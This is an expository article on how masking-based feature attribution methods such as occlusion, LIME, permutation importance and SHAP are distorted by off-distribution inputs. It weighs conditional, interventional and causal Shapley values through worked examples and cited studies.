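# How masked inputs outside the training distribution distort explanations of a model

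## How explanations by masking work

A feature attribution is a score for how much one part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The part, or feature, may be a column of a table, a patch of an image, a word or a sentence. Many standard methods compute attributions by masking, which means they hide some features, run the model on what remains, and treat the change in output as the importance of the hidden features. Developers use the scores to find out what a model relies on, and auditors use them to check that it does not rely on something it shouldn't.

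Masking can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out patches that are irrelevant to the diagnosis changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible. Anyone who scored patches by the change in output would conclude that these irrelevant patches had supported the diagnosis. It is more likely that the black squares themselves pushed the classifier toward "healthy", a distortion that researchers call missingness bias.

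### The common recipe

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods share one procedure. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behavior they measure, and how they summarize the measurements.

To explain the output of a model f on an input x, the analyst first divides x into d features, which need not match the units the model takes in. For example, an image model takes in three color values per pixel, while an explanation usually scores whole patches. The analyst then picks a subset S of features to keep. Most models need a value in every slot, so a replacement rule determines what fills the slots of the other features. The rule may insert a fixed value such as zero or gray, a special token, a random draw from other examples, or content from a generative model. Occasionally it can insert nothing, as when a text model works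 from word counts and the analyst deletes a word. A fixed input that supplies the replacement values, such as an all-black image, is called a baseline.

The analyst then runs f on the composite input and records the output as v(S), averaging over several runs if the replacement is random. With a fixed baseline r, this is

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; r_{\bar S}),$$

where the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take theirs from r. The function v is the value function. It gives the output assigned to the model when only the features in S are treated as known. A last rule condenses the recorded values into one score per feature. A complete record has 2^d entries, which means 4 for two features and more than a million for twenty.

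Some replacement rules fail to hide the features they are meant to remove. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognizable, so they still influence the model's output.

In a made-up example used for the rest of this section, a model rates how positive the review "not bad" is, from 0 to 100. It scores the full text 70, "not" followed by a blank 40, a blank followed by "bad" 10, and two blanks 50.

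### Occlusion, LIME and permutation importance

Occlusion hides one feature at a time from the complete input and scores that feature by how much the model's output drops. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the original version, in which a gray square slides across a photograph and the probability of the correct class is recorded at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if a ball in the picture was still visible.

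For "not bad", occlusion gives "not" a score of 70 − 10 = 60 and "bad" a score of 70 − 40 = 30. These add up to 90, but the full review scores only 20 points higher than two blanks. The two words have a large joint effect, and removing them one at a time counts it twice.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, masks many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch off random sets of words, or gray out random sets of image patches, and query the model on each result. They then fit a simple linear model g to the outputs, giving more weight to masked inputs z that lie closer to the original. The fit minimizes

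$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where π is the closeness weight and z′ lists which features are on and which are off. The coefficients of g are the attributions, and a cap on their number keeps the explanation short.

LIME can find real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. In the training data, "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. These counts do not depend on masking, so they make the evidence for the fault much stronger than a heat map alone would.

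Permutation importance scores a feature for a whole dataset and not for a single prediction. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. As Hooker and Mentch (2019) describe it in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the analyst shuffles one column of the table, so that each row receives some other row's value, and measures how much the model's error grows:

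$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl( L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr) \Bigr).$$

Here L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, y_i is the true answer for row i, and the superscript marks the row after column j is shuffled. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses a ratio instead of the difference. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling the feature leaves the expected loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The paper uses the ratio to study how far a proprietary score for predicting reoffending might depend on race and sex.

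### The Shapley value and SHAP

Occlusion looks only at what happens when a feature leaves the complete input. The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, also looks at what happens when the feature joins every smaller set. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work. To pay one employee fairly, compare the profit with and without her for every possible group of colleagues, then average the differences. With features in place of employees,

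$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where D is the set of all d features. The fraction comes from imagining that features arrive one by one. It is the share of all d! arrival orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two words can be added in two orders. If "not" is added first, it changes the output by 40 − 50 = −10, and "bad" then adds 70 − 40 = 30. If "bad" is added first, it changes the output by 10 − 50 = −40, and "not" then adds 70 − 10 = 60. Averaging over the two orders gives "not" a Shapley value of 25 and "bad" a value of −5, whereas occlusion gave "bad" a score of +30 from the same four outputs. The two Shapley values sum to 20, the difference between the outputs for the full review and for two blanks.

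The weights for each size of S, from zero features to d − 1, add up to the same total, 1/d. If an analyst cuts an image into 100 patches, half of every patch's score therefore comes from comparisons in which at most 49 of the other patches are visible, and few models train on images like that.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known application of the Shapley value to machine learning. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the visible features, and uses the Shapley values of v as the attributions. Its general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With four features, a mask that leaves one or three visible gets weight 1/4, and a mask that leaves two visible gets 1/8.

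Much of SHAP's appeal rests on a uniqueness theorem. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), a paper on fairness, lists the four properties, or axioms, that single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with everything visible and the output with everything hidden.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
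- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

No other way of dividing v among the features satisfies all four.

This guarantee is limited because the axioms constrain how v is shared out but not how v is chosen. As Chen and colleagues put it, machine learning models "are not coalitional games by default", so somebody has to build v first. Suppose that with a different blank symbol, the review model returns 20 instead of 40 for "not" followed by a blank, and the other three outputs stay the same. The Shapley values become 15 for "not" and 5 for "bad". The word "bad" now counts in the review's favor, although all four axioms still hold.

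Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the scores. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Inputs that could not occur

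A model's training distribution is the probability distribution that its training examples come from. The support of this distribution is, loosely, the set of inputs it can produce. An off-distribution input has little or no probability under the training distribution.

An input can be off-distribution even when every value in it is ordinary. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a table whose third column is always the product of the first two. If the 6 in the row 2, 3, 6 is hidden and replaced with a value from another row, the result might be 2, 3, 1, an impossible combination. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical table with columns for gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In *Trustworthy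 Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) add the example of retired children and note that SHAP is open to the same problem.

### What a correct score would be

To judge a score, we need some idea of the quantity that the method is meant to compute. This quantity is called the estimand, and it is distinct from the procedure that approximates it. For Fisher and colleagues, the estimand is a ratio of expected losses over the whole population, which an analyst estimates by computing the ratio on one dataset.

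A well-estimated score may still fail to explain the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the model produces its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. That degree is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models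 with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

### Three ways a score can be wrong

The analyst may have chosen the wrong quantity to estimate. Chen and colleagues show how easily this can happen, using a linear model, a single person and a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1. The model and the person are equivalent in both cases and the arithmetic is exact, but the zero baseline represents a man under the first coding and a woman under the second.

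SHAP has a subtler version of the same problem. In its definition, the hidden features are drawn from their distribution given the visible ones (the conditional value function), but in practice Kernel SHAP draws them independently of the visible ones (the interventional value function). Kumar and colleagues tabulate this mismatch between the value functions proposed for different methods and those their algorithms approximate. In general, the two functions agree only when the features are independent, which real features seldom are.

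Poor estimation is a separate source of error. Computing a Shapley value exactly takes a number of model runs that grows exponentially with the number of features, so practical algorithms sample subsets or exploit the structure of a particular type of model. Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they estimate the result, because the two choices cause different problems. Sampling noise is the least serious of these, since it shrinks as the analyst runs more masks and can be measured by repeating the calculation with new random draws. Conditional draws introduce an error that is harder to remove. The analyst has to fit a second model to predict the hidden features from the visible ones, and running more masks doesn't correct that model's mistakes.

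Even with the intended estimand and unlimited computing power, the model's output at the masked input may be arbitrary, because training pushes a model toward correct answers on the training distribution and may leave its behavior elsewhere almost unconstrained. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the extreme case of a model that matches the true function everywhere on the data, and so has zero test error, but departs from it elsewhere. Its Shapley values can differ drastically from those of the true function. For example, two versions of the review model could give identical outputs for every review ever written and still return 40 and 20 for "not" followed by a blank. Their explanations would then differ on whether "bad" helped or hurt.

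Frye and colleagues measured the effect in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), using synthetic data where they knew which five features explained each outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five did not receive the largest Shapley values. When the method chose replacements for the masked features without regard to the visible ones, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at a higher one. Replacements that took the visible features into account produced far fewer errors. More sampling would not have closed the gap, because it only gives a more precise average of the model's arbitrary outputs.

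One can dispute whether this last fault is an error. A model has an output for every possible input, including masked ones, so a score based on those outputs can accurately describe the function the model computes. This is a fair reply if the analyst wants to understand the function itself. But a doctor who asks why the classifier labeled this scan "tumor" is asking about scans, and the output for a half-blackened image helps her only to the extent that the classifier treats black patches as missing information.

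## Conditional and interventional attributions

When features are correlated, the mismatch between SHAP's definition and Kernel SHAP matters because the conditional and interventional value functions can give different explanations of the same prediction. Researchers have disagreed since about 2019 over which explanation is right.

### Three value functions

Let X be a random example from the data and x the input that the analyst wants to explain. The interventional value function is

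$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where the hidden features follow their own distribution, whatever the visible ones are. The conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

where the hidden features follow the distribution they have among examples that share x's visible values.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates the difference with a table of data. The conditional function averages the model's output over the rows that match x in the visible columns. The interventional function replaces the visible columns in every row with x's values, then averages the model's output over all the modified rows. Suppose the columns are age and whether the person has a driver's license, and only the age of a 12-year-old is visible. The conditional average includes only the rows for 12-year-olds,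 none of whom can legally drive. The interventional average includes 12-year-old license holders, in the same proportion as license holders in the whole table.

Written as sums over the possible values z of the hidden features, the two functions differ only in their weights:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \sum_z f(x_S, z)\,p(z \mid x_S), \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \sum_z f(x_S, z)\,p(z).$$

If the hidden features are independent of the visible ones, then p(z | x_S) = p(z), so the conditional and interventional value functions are equal. If this holds for every subset S, the Shapley values are equal too.

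The fixed-baseline version, v(S) = f(x_S, r), uses a single baseline r instead of averaging over many. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the resulting Shapley values Baseline Shapley. The paper also defines a version that draws baselines at random from the data and averages their Baseline Shapley scores, and these averages equal the interventional attributions.

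### Four models that agree on every real input

Suppose two binary features, x1 and x2, are always equal, with half of all examples at (0,0) and half at (1,1). The four models "x1", "x2", "x1 AND x2", and "x1 OR x2" all return 0 on (0,0) and 1 on (1,1), so no test on real data can distinguish them. They differ only on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur.

At the input (1,1), every model has v = 1/2 with both features hidden and v = 1 with both visible, under either value function. With two features, the Shapley value of the first is

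$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

Under the conditional function, conditioning on one feature being 1 fixes the other at 1 too. So v({1}) = v({2}) = 1, and each feature gets ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = 0.25 for all four models.

Under the interventional function, the hidden feature is 0 half the time even though the visible one is 1. This gives v({1}) = ½ f(1,1) + ½ f(1,0) and v({2}) = ½ f(1,1) + ½ f(0,1).

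| Model | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | Interventional v({1}), v({2}) | Interventional attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x1 AND x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x1 OR x2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Putting these values into the Shapley formula gives

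$$\phi_1^{\text{int}} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,1)\bigr].$$

Every difference between the models' interventional scores therefore comes from outputs that no data ever tested. A fifth model could return 10 on (1,0) and 0 on (0,1) and still be perfect on every real example. Its interventional attributions would be 2.75 and −2.25. The conditional attributions would still be 0.25 each, because they cannot distinguish any of these models. (Interventional attributions can't separate AND from OR either, since the two differ in how the features interact.)

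*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the "x1" model to argue against conditional attributions. The second feature is irrelevant to a program that returns the first, yet conditional attributions give it half the credit. A defender of conditional attributions can answer that the only ways to find out which feature the program returns are to read the program or feed it impossible inputs.

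The attributions also depend on whether the hidden features keep their dependence on each other. In Kernel SHAP they do, although they are independent of the visible features. Kumar and colleagues point out that Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method, draws each hidden feature separately from its own distribution, which removes this dependence too. In the example, this changes the average output with both features hidden to 1/4 for AND and 3/4 for OR. Each feature's attribution becomes 0.375 under AND and 0.125 under OR.

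### A linear model with correlated features

The same split of credit appears with continuous features, even when every input is possible. Let f(x) = β1x1 + β2x2, where the features are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The expected value of each feature given the other is ρ times the other's value.

If only x1 is visible, the interventional function replaces x2 by its overall mean, 0, and returns β1x1. The conditional function replaces x2 by ρx1 and returns β1x1 + β2ρx1. Doing the same for x2 and applying the Shapley formula gives

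$$\phi_1^{\text{int}} = \beta_1 x_1, \qquad \phi_1^{\text{cond}} = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac12\rho\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2).$$

Rozenfeld derives the conditional formula and finds its second term hard to interpret. That term moves credit between the features according to how well each predicts the other. For example, when β = (1, 0), the model ignores the second feature. With ρ = 0.9 and x = (1, 1), the interventional attributions are then 1 and 0, while the conditional ones are 0.55 and 0.45.

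The transfer can also give a feature a score larger than its own contribution. If the second value is −1 instead of 1, the prediction is still 1, but the conditional attributions become 1.45 and −0.45. Given only the second value, the expected prediction is −0.9, so that value counts as evidence against the model's output.

When ρ = 0, both formulas reduce to β1x1. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proves the general result for linear models with independent features, where each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from its average.

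### The case for interventional attributions

Janzing and colleagues argue that because a program's inputs cause its output, we should measure what an input contributes by setting it to a value and leaving the other inputs alone. Observing its value also changes what we expect the other inputs to be, so a conditional score mixes the input's effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. They conclude that Kernel SHAP's supposed approximation was the right quantity, and that trying to improve it by estimating conditional distributions more accurately is misguided.

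Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero to a feature that never changes the value function v. Users want that guarantee for a feature that never changes the model f, and conditional attributions do not provide it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten features from the records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitting method set seven of the ten coefficients to exactly zero, but conditional attributions gave all seven of those features non-zero scores. An analyst checking that a model ignores a forbidden feature could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

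Sundararajan and Najmi raise another objection, about data with continuous features. If no two patients share an exact blood pressure, conditioning on this patient's blood pressure leaves only one row of the training table, and hiding or showing the other features makes no difference. The first feature revealed in each order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to produce this result. This is an argument against treating the training table as the whole distribution. A smooth distribution avoids the problem but has to be estimated, and they found that different amounts of smoothing changed the scores.

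They prefer a fixed baseline because even interventional scores depend on how common each value is. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The value 2 occurs 90% of the time for x1 and 50% for x2. At the input (2, 2), x1 gets 0.1 and x2 gets 0.5, although f weights them equally. Janzing and colleagues accept this result because, if the question is why an output differs from the average, the more unusual value should get more of the credit.

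Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, but these are weaker evidence than their argument. They measured how far each kind of score fell from "coefficient times distance from the average", which they took as the correct attribution. For a linear model, that is the interventional attribution. The interventional scores came closer to it on both simulated Gaussian data and smartphone motion data, because their errors were sampling noise, while the errors of the conditional scores included the difference between the two estimands.

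### The case for conditional attributions

For Aas and colleagues, v(S) should be the best estimate of the model's prediction given only the features in S. The conditional expectation meets this goal because it has the smallest expected squared error of all guesses based on those features. It also uses what the known features tell us about the missing ones, as a person does when they estimate a house's floor area knowing that it has six bedrooms. Aas and colleagues warn that Kernel SHAP's assumption that features are independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

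Here too, whether an attribution is wrong depends on the estimand. Aas and colleagues measure accuracy by distance from the conditional Shapley values, which they call the true ones. Their simulations and those of Janzing and colleagues each confirm that a method designed to estimate one kind of value, conditional or interventional, estimates the other poorly.

Frye and colleagues, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give a non-circular argument for conditional attributions. When features depend on each other, they obey constraints, such as x1 − x2 = 0 in the four-model example. Adding a multiple of x1 − x2 to a model's formula changes its interventional attributions but none of its outputs on real data. Conditional attributions stay the same because they depend only on outputs at inputs that can occur.

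If the other columns of a table reveal a sensitive feature such as a person's sex, a developer can have the model reconstruct it from those columns instead of reading the sex column. The model then makes the same decisions, but its interventional score for sex is zero.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex, aggregated over the dataset, fell to zero, but the conditional scores for the two networks were similar. So an interventional score of zero is poor evidence that a model's decisions are unrelated to sex.

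Frye and colleagues also show that as a model improves, its conditional attributions converge to values that do not depend on the model. For a perfect model, v_cond(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S. They checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions.

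The check confirms that conditional attributions measure how informative the features are. It also shows that two perfect models must receive identical conditional explanations, even if they work in completely different ways. This is a weakness because the scores provide no information about how either model works beyond what could be learned from the data.

### Should an unused feature get credit?

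Kumar and colleagues call this question the indirect influence debate. It concerns a feature that never changes a model's output on its own but is correlated with features that do. They describe one camp that would credit such a feature, because the model receives information about it through the others. The standard example is redlining, in which a lender turns down applicants from certain neighborhoods and so excludes people by race without recording race. The opposing camp considers it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model does not use.

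A conditional score would detect redlining, but a non-zero score can also arise without it. If an income model uses only weekly working hours, and men in the population work longer hours on average, sex gets a non-zero conditional score. Sex would also get a non-zero score if the model had reconstructed it from other columns and penalized women directly. Most people would judge those two models differently, so an auditor who finds a non-zero score still has to investigate how it arose.

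Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues consider a table with an exact copy of an existing column. In the linear example above, with β = (1, 0) and ρ = 0.9, the used feature scored 0.55 and the unused one 0.45. If the table also contains a copy of the unused feature, the used feature's score drops to 0.40, and the two identical columns score 0.30 each. With nine identical columns, the used feature would score 0.19. The model and its predictions stay the same in every case. Two fairness audits of one model could therefore disagree because one of them included a redundant column.

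Interventional attributions avoid this problem when the model ignores the extra columns, because those columns get zero and the other scores do not change. However, they rely on off-distribution inputs, and more data does not always remove this difficulty. In the four-model example, a million more examples would not test the outputs on (1,0) and (0,1), because the two features would be equal in every example. Rozenfeld therefore underrates the difficulty when he treats it as a practical one, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, and as less serious than what he sees as a basic flaw in the conditional approach.

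Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional methods a catch-22. A conditional method avoids untested inputs, but in principle it needs a separate distribution for each of the 2^d subsets of features. The researchers see this as a reason for caution about Shapley-based explanations in general.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both kinds of attribution are legitimate and that the choice should depend on the application. They call interventional scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data".

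"True to the Model or True to the Data?" illustrates the use of interventional Shapley values with a logistic regression trained on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, the features were ranked by Shapley value and set to their averages one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. An applicant who followed the conditional ranking could waste effort on features that the model did not use.

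The result was almost guaranteed because, as the paper acknowledges, a feature's interventional score in a linear model is exactly the change in the model's log odds when that feature moves to its average. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one feature while the others stay fixed. Still, a rejected applicant is likely to ask about the lender's formula, and the experiment addresses that question.

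Chen, Janizek and colleagues use health data to show that conditional attributions can give importance to a feature the model doesn't use. From a survey of 25,535 people in the United States, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, and including it in the explanation lowered the importance of the other features. The researchers suggest that this could help reveal reliance on a sensitive feature that a developer had removed, though they add that a simple analysis of correlations would also do so.

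Their case for being true to the data comes from cancer research. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. Conditional scores can credit a gene the model doesn't use, which helps here because the lasso may have dropped the gene that matters in favor of a close correlate.

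But the researchers got about the same benefit from interventional scores by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. These scores took seconds to compute, while the conditional ones had taken six hours. If the aim is to learn about the data, it may be easier to change the model than the explanation.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that conditional scores are true to both the model and the data, not just the data, because they still depend on the model. They imagine a program that returns its first feature and ignores its second. If a court uses it with a previous offense as the first feature and race as the second, a defendant should learn that race played no part in the calculation. If a hospital uses it to predict the risk of a heart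 attack, with a high heart rate as the first feature and obesity as the second, a patient might want to hear that obesity matters, since losing weight could lower the heart rate.

Michiels and colleagues would report both explanations by splitting each conditional score into a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part is the effect of setting the feature while the hidden features keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the effect of what the feature reveals about the hidden ones. In the linear example, the used feature's score of 0.55 is entirely direct, and the unused feature's 0.45 is entirely indirect. The split shows where the credit comes from, but the used feature's direct part still differs from its interventional score of 1. Computing the direct part also brings back off-distribution inputs, because the hidden features no longer depend on the feature just set.

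### Setting an input and changing the world

The hospital example assumes that losing weight would lower the patient's heart rate. Neither value function includes this causal assumption. The conditional function captures only the correlation between obesity and heart rate, which would also exist if a third factor caused both.

The name "interventional" comes from Judea Pearl's do-operator, in which do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, rather than observing that X equals x. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program, and they intervene on the numbers. Typing a different weight into a form does not change anyone's heart rate, so the other inputs keep their usual distribution, and the do-operator yields exactly the interventional value function. This requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that a program's inputs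 determine its output.

Other papers use "interventional" differently. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional baseline" for a baseline that follows the causal structure of the data, and "random baseline" for independent draws. Readers therefore have to check the formula to know which quantity a paper computes.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the do-operator to the world. Their value function is

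$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

where setting a feature also changes whatever it causes. If season affects temperature, then setting the season to winter makes the hidden temperature colder. Setting the temperature leaves the season as it was. A feature can therefore earn credit directly, through its own input slot, or indirectly, through the features it influences.

They compare four causal structures that would produce identical data. For the linear example with β = (1, 0), ρ = 0.9 and x = (1, 1), the table gives the score their analysis assigns to the second feature, which the model ignores.

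| How the features are related | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second causes the first | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The first causes the second | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| An unseen factor causes both | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Only the causal scores distinguish the stories, and only because the analyst has supplied the right one. Rozenfeld objects that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation. He shows that the second feature's conditional score is the average of 0.9, which it gets if it drives the first feature, and 0, which it gets if the first feature drives it. That average makes little sense as a causal estimate, but it is harmless as a measure of information, since either feature can help predict the other whichever one is the cause. His point is an argument against reading conditional scores causally, which Aas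 and colleagues do not need to do.

Heskes and colleagues tried causal attributions on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional attributions explained both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal attributions also attributed part of the predictions to the season, reflecting that 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. Which explanation is better depends on whether one is asking about the model's formula or about the reasons for the demand.

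The method requires at least a partial causal ordering of the features. For features with no clear order, it also requires a judgment about whether they affect each other or share a hidden cause. Asymmetric Shapley values, a related proposal, average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues show that these values can be unstable. For a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, each feature gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If the first feature is declared to precede the second, with a causal effect of strength zero, the scores change to 0 and 1/2.

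Causal knowledge does not eliminate off-distribution inputs. If an unseen factor causes both features in the four-model example, setting one leaves the other free to vary, so the analyst again has to run the model on (1,0). *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes to avoid this by restricting the calculation to inputs that resemble the data.

### Collider bias

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, identify a different way in which conditional attributions can mislead. Imagine a blood test for diabetes, taken by a patient who has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. The measured glucose is

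$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is random noise. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes: 15% of patients have the disease whatever they eat.

Among patients with the same glucose reading, however, breakfast is informative about diabetes. With a reading of 130, the formula implies a 99% probability of diabetes if C is 20, about 21% if C is 60, and less than 0.1% if C is 100. A large breakfast accounts for the high reading, which makes diabetes less likely. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. The conditional Shapley values for a carbohydrate-rich breakfast are therefore negative, as if it protected against diabetes.

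The proposed correction treats the feature under study differently from the features that form its context. Martin and Haufe observe the former but intervene on the latter:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr].$$

These differences replace v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) in the Shapley formula. Setting a patient's glucose from outside cuts its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so glucose no longer creates an association between them, and breakfast now gets a score of zero. The information about breakfast counts instead toward the importance of glucose, which is easier to interpret when C is known.

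In a second simulated example, conditional scores made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and the corrected scores reversed this. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target protein when considered alone. Its conditional scores were mixed or negative, while its corrected scores stayed slightly positive.

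These results concern the outcome Y rather than a model's predictions, since the formula contains no model. A good diabetes model should subtract the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading, so its output falls when C rises and G stays fixed. Both interventional and conditional attributions reflect this. The corrected score of zero is the right answer to whether breakfast is linked to diabetes, but it does not mean that the model ignores breakfast. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that many popular methods give importance to variables like C that have no association with the target, and notes that for Shapley values this may depend on the value function.

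The correction also requires the causal graph, which experts usually have to supply, and two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a context. It does not extend directly to images, because a causal graph needs variables with a fixed meaning, and the same pixel may show a tumor in one scan and healthy tissue in the next.

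## Functional ANOVA when inputs depend on each other

Engineers faced the problem of correlated features before SHAP existed, in uncertainty quantification, which studies how uncertainty about a simulation's inputs affects its output. An analyst may want to know, for example, which inputs account for most of the variation in a predicted temperature or load. Here f is a simulation instead of a trained model, and its inputs are the features. The standard tool is functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits f into a constant, an effect for each feature, and interactions between two or more features. There is one accepted way to make the split when the features are independent, but there are several when they are dependent. Choosing among them is much the same as choosing between conditional and interventional attributions.

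### Hoeffding's decomposition

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the version for independent features in 1948. It writes f as a sum with one component for every subset A of the feature set D:

$$f(x) = \sum_{A \subseteq D} f_A(x_A).$$

With two features, the components are a constant, an effect f₁ of the first feature, an effect f₂ of the second, and an interaction f₁₂. The constant is the average output. Every other component is the expected output given the features in A, minus everything that smaller subsets of A already explain. Written out, this is an inclusion-exclusion formula:

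$$f_A(x_A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|B|}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_B = x_B\bigr].$$

The expectations are values of the conditional value function, which equals the interventional one as long as the features are independent.

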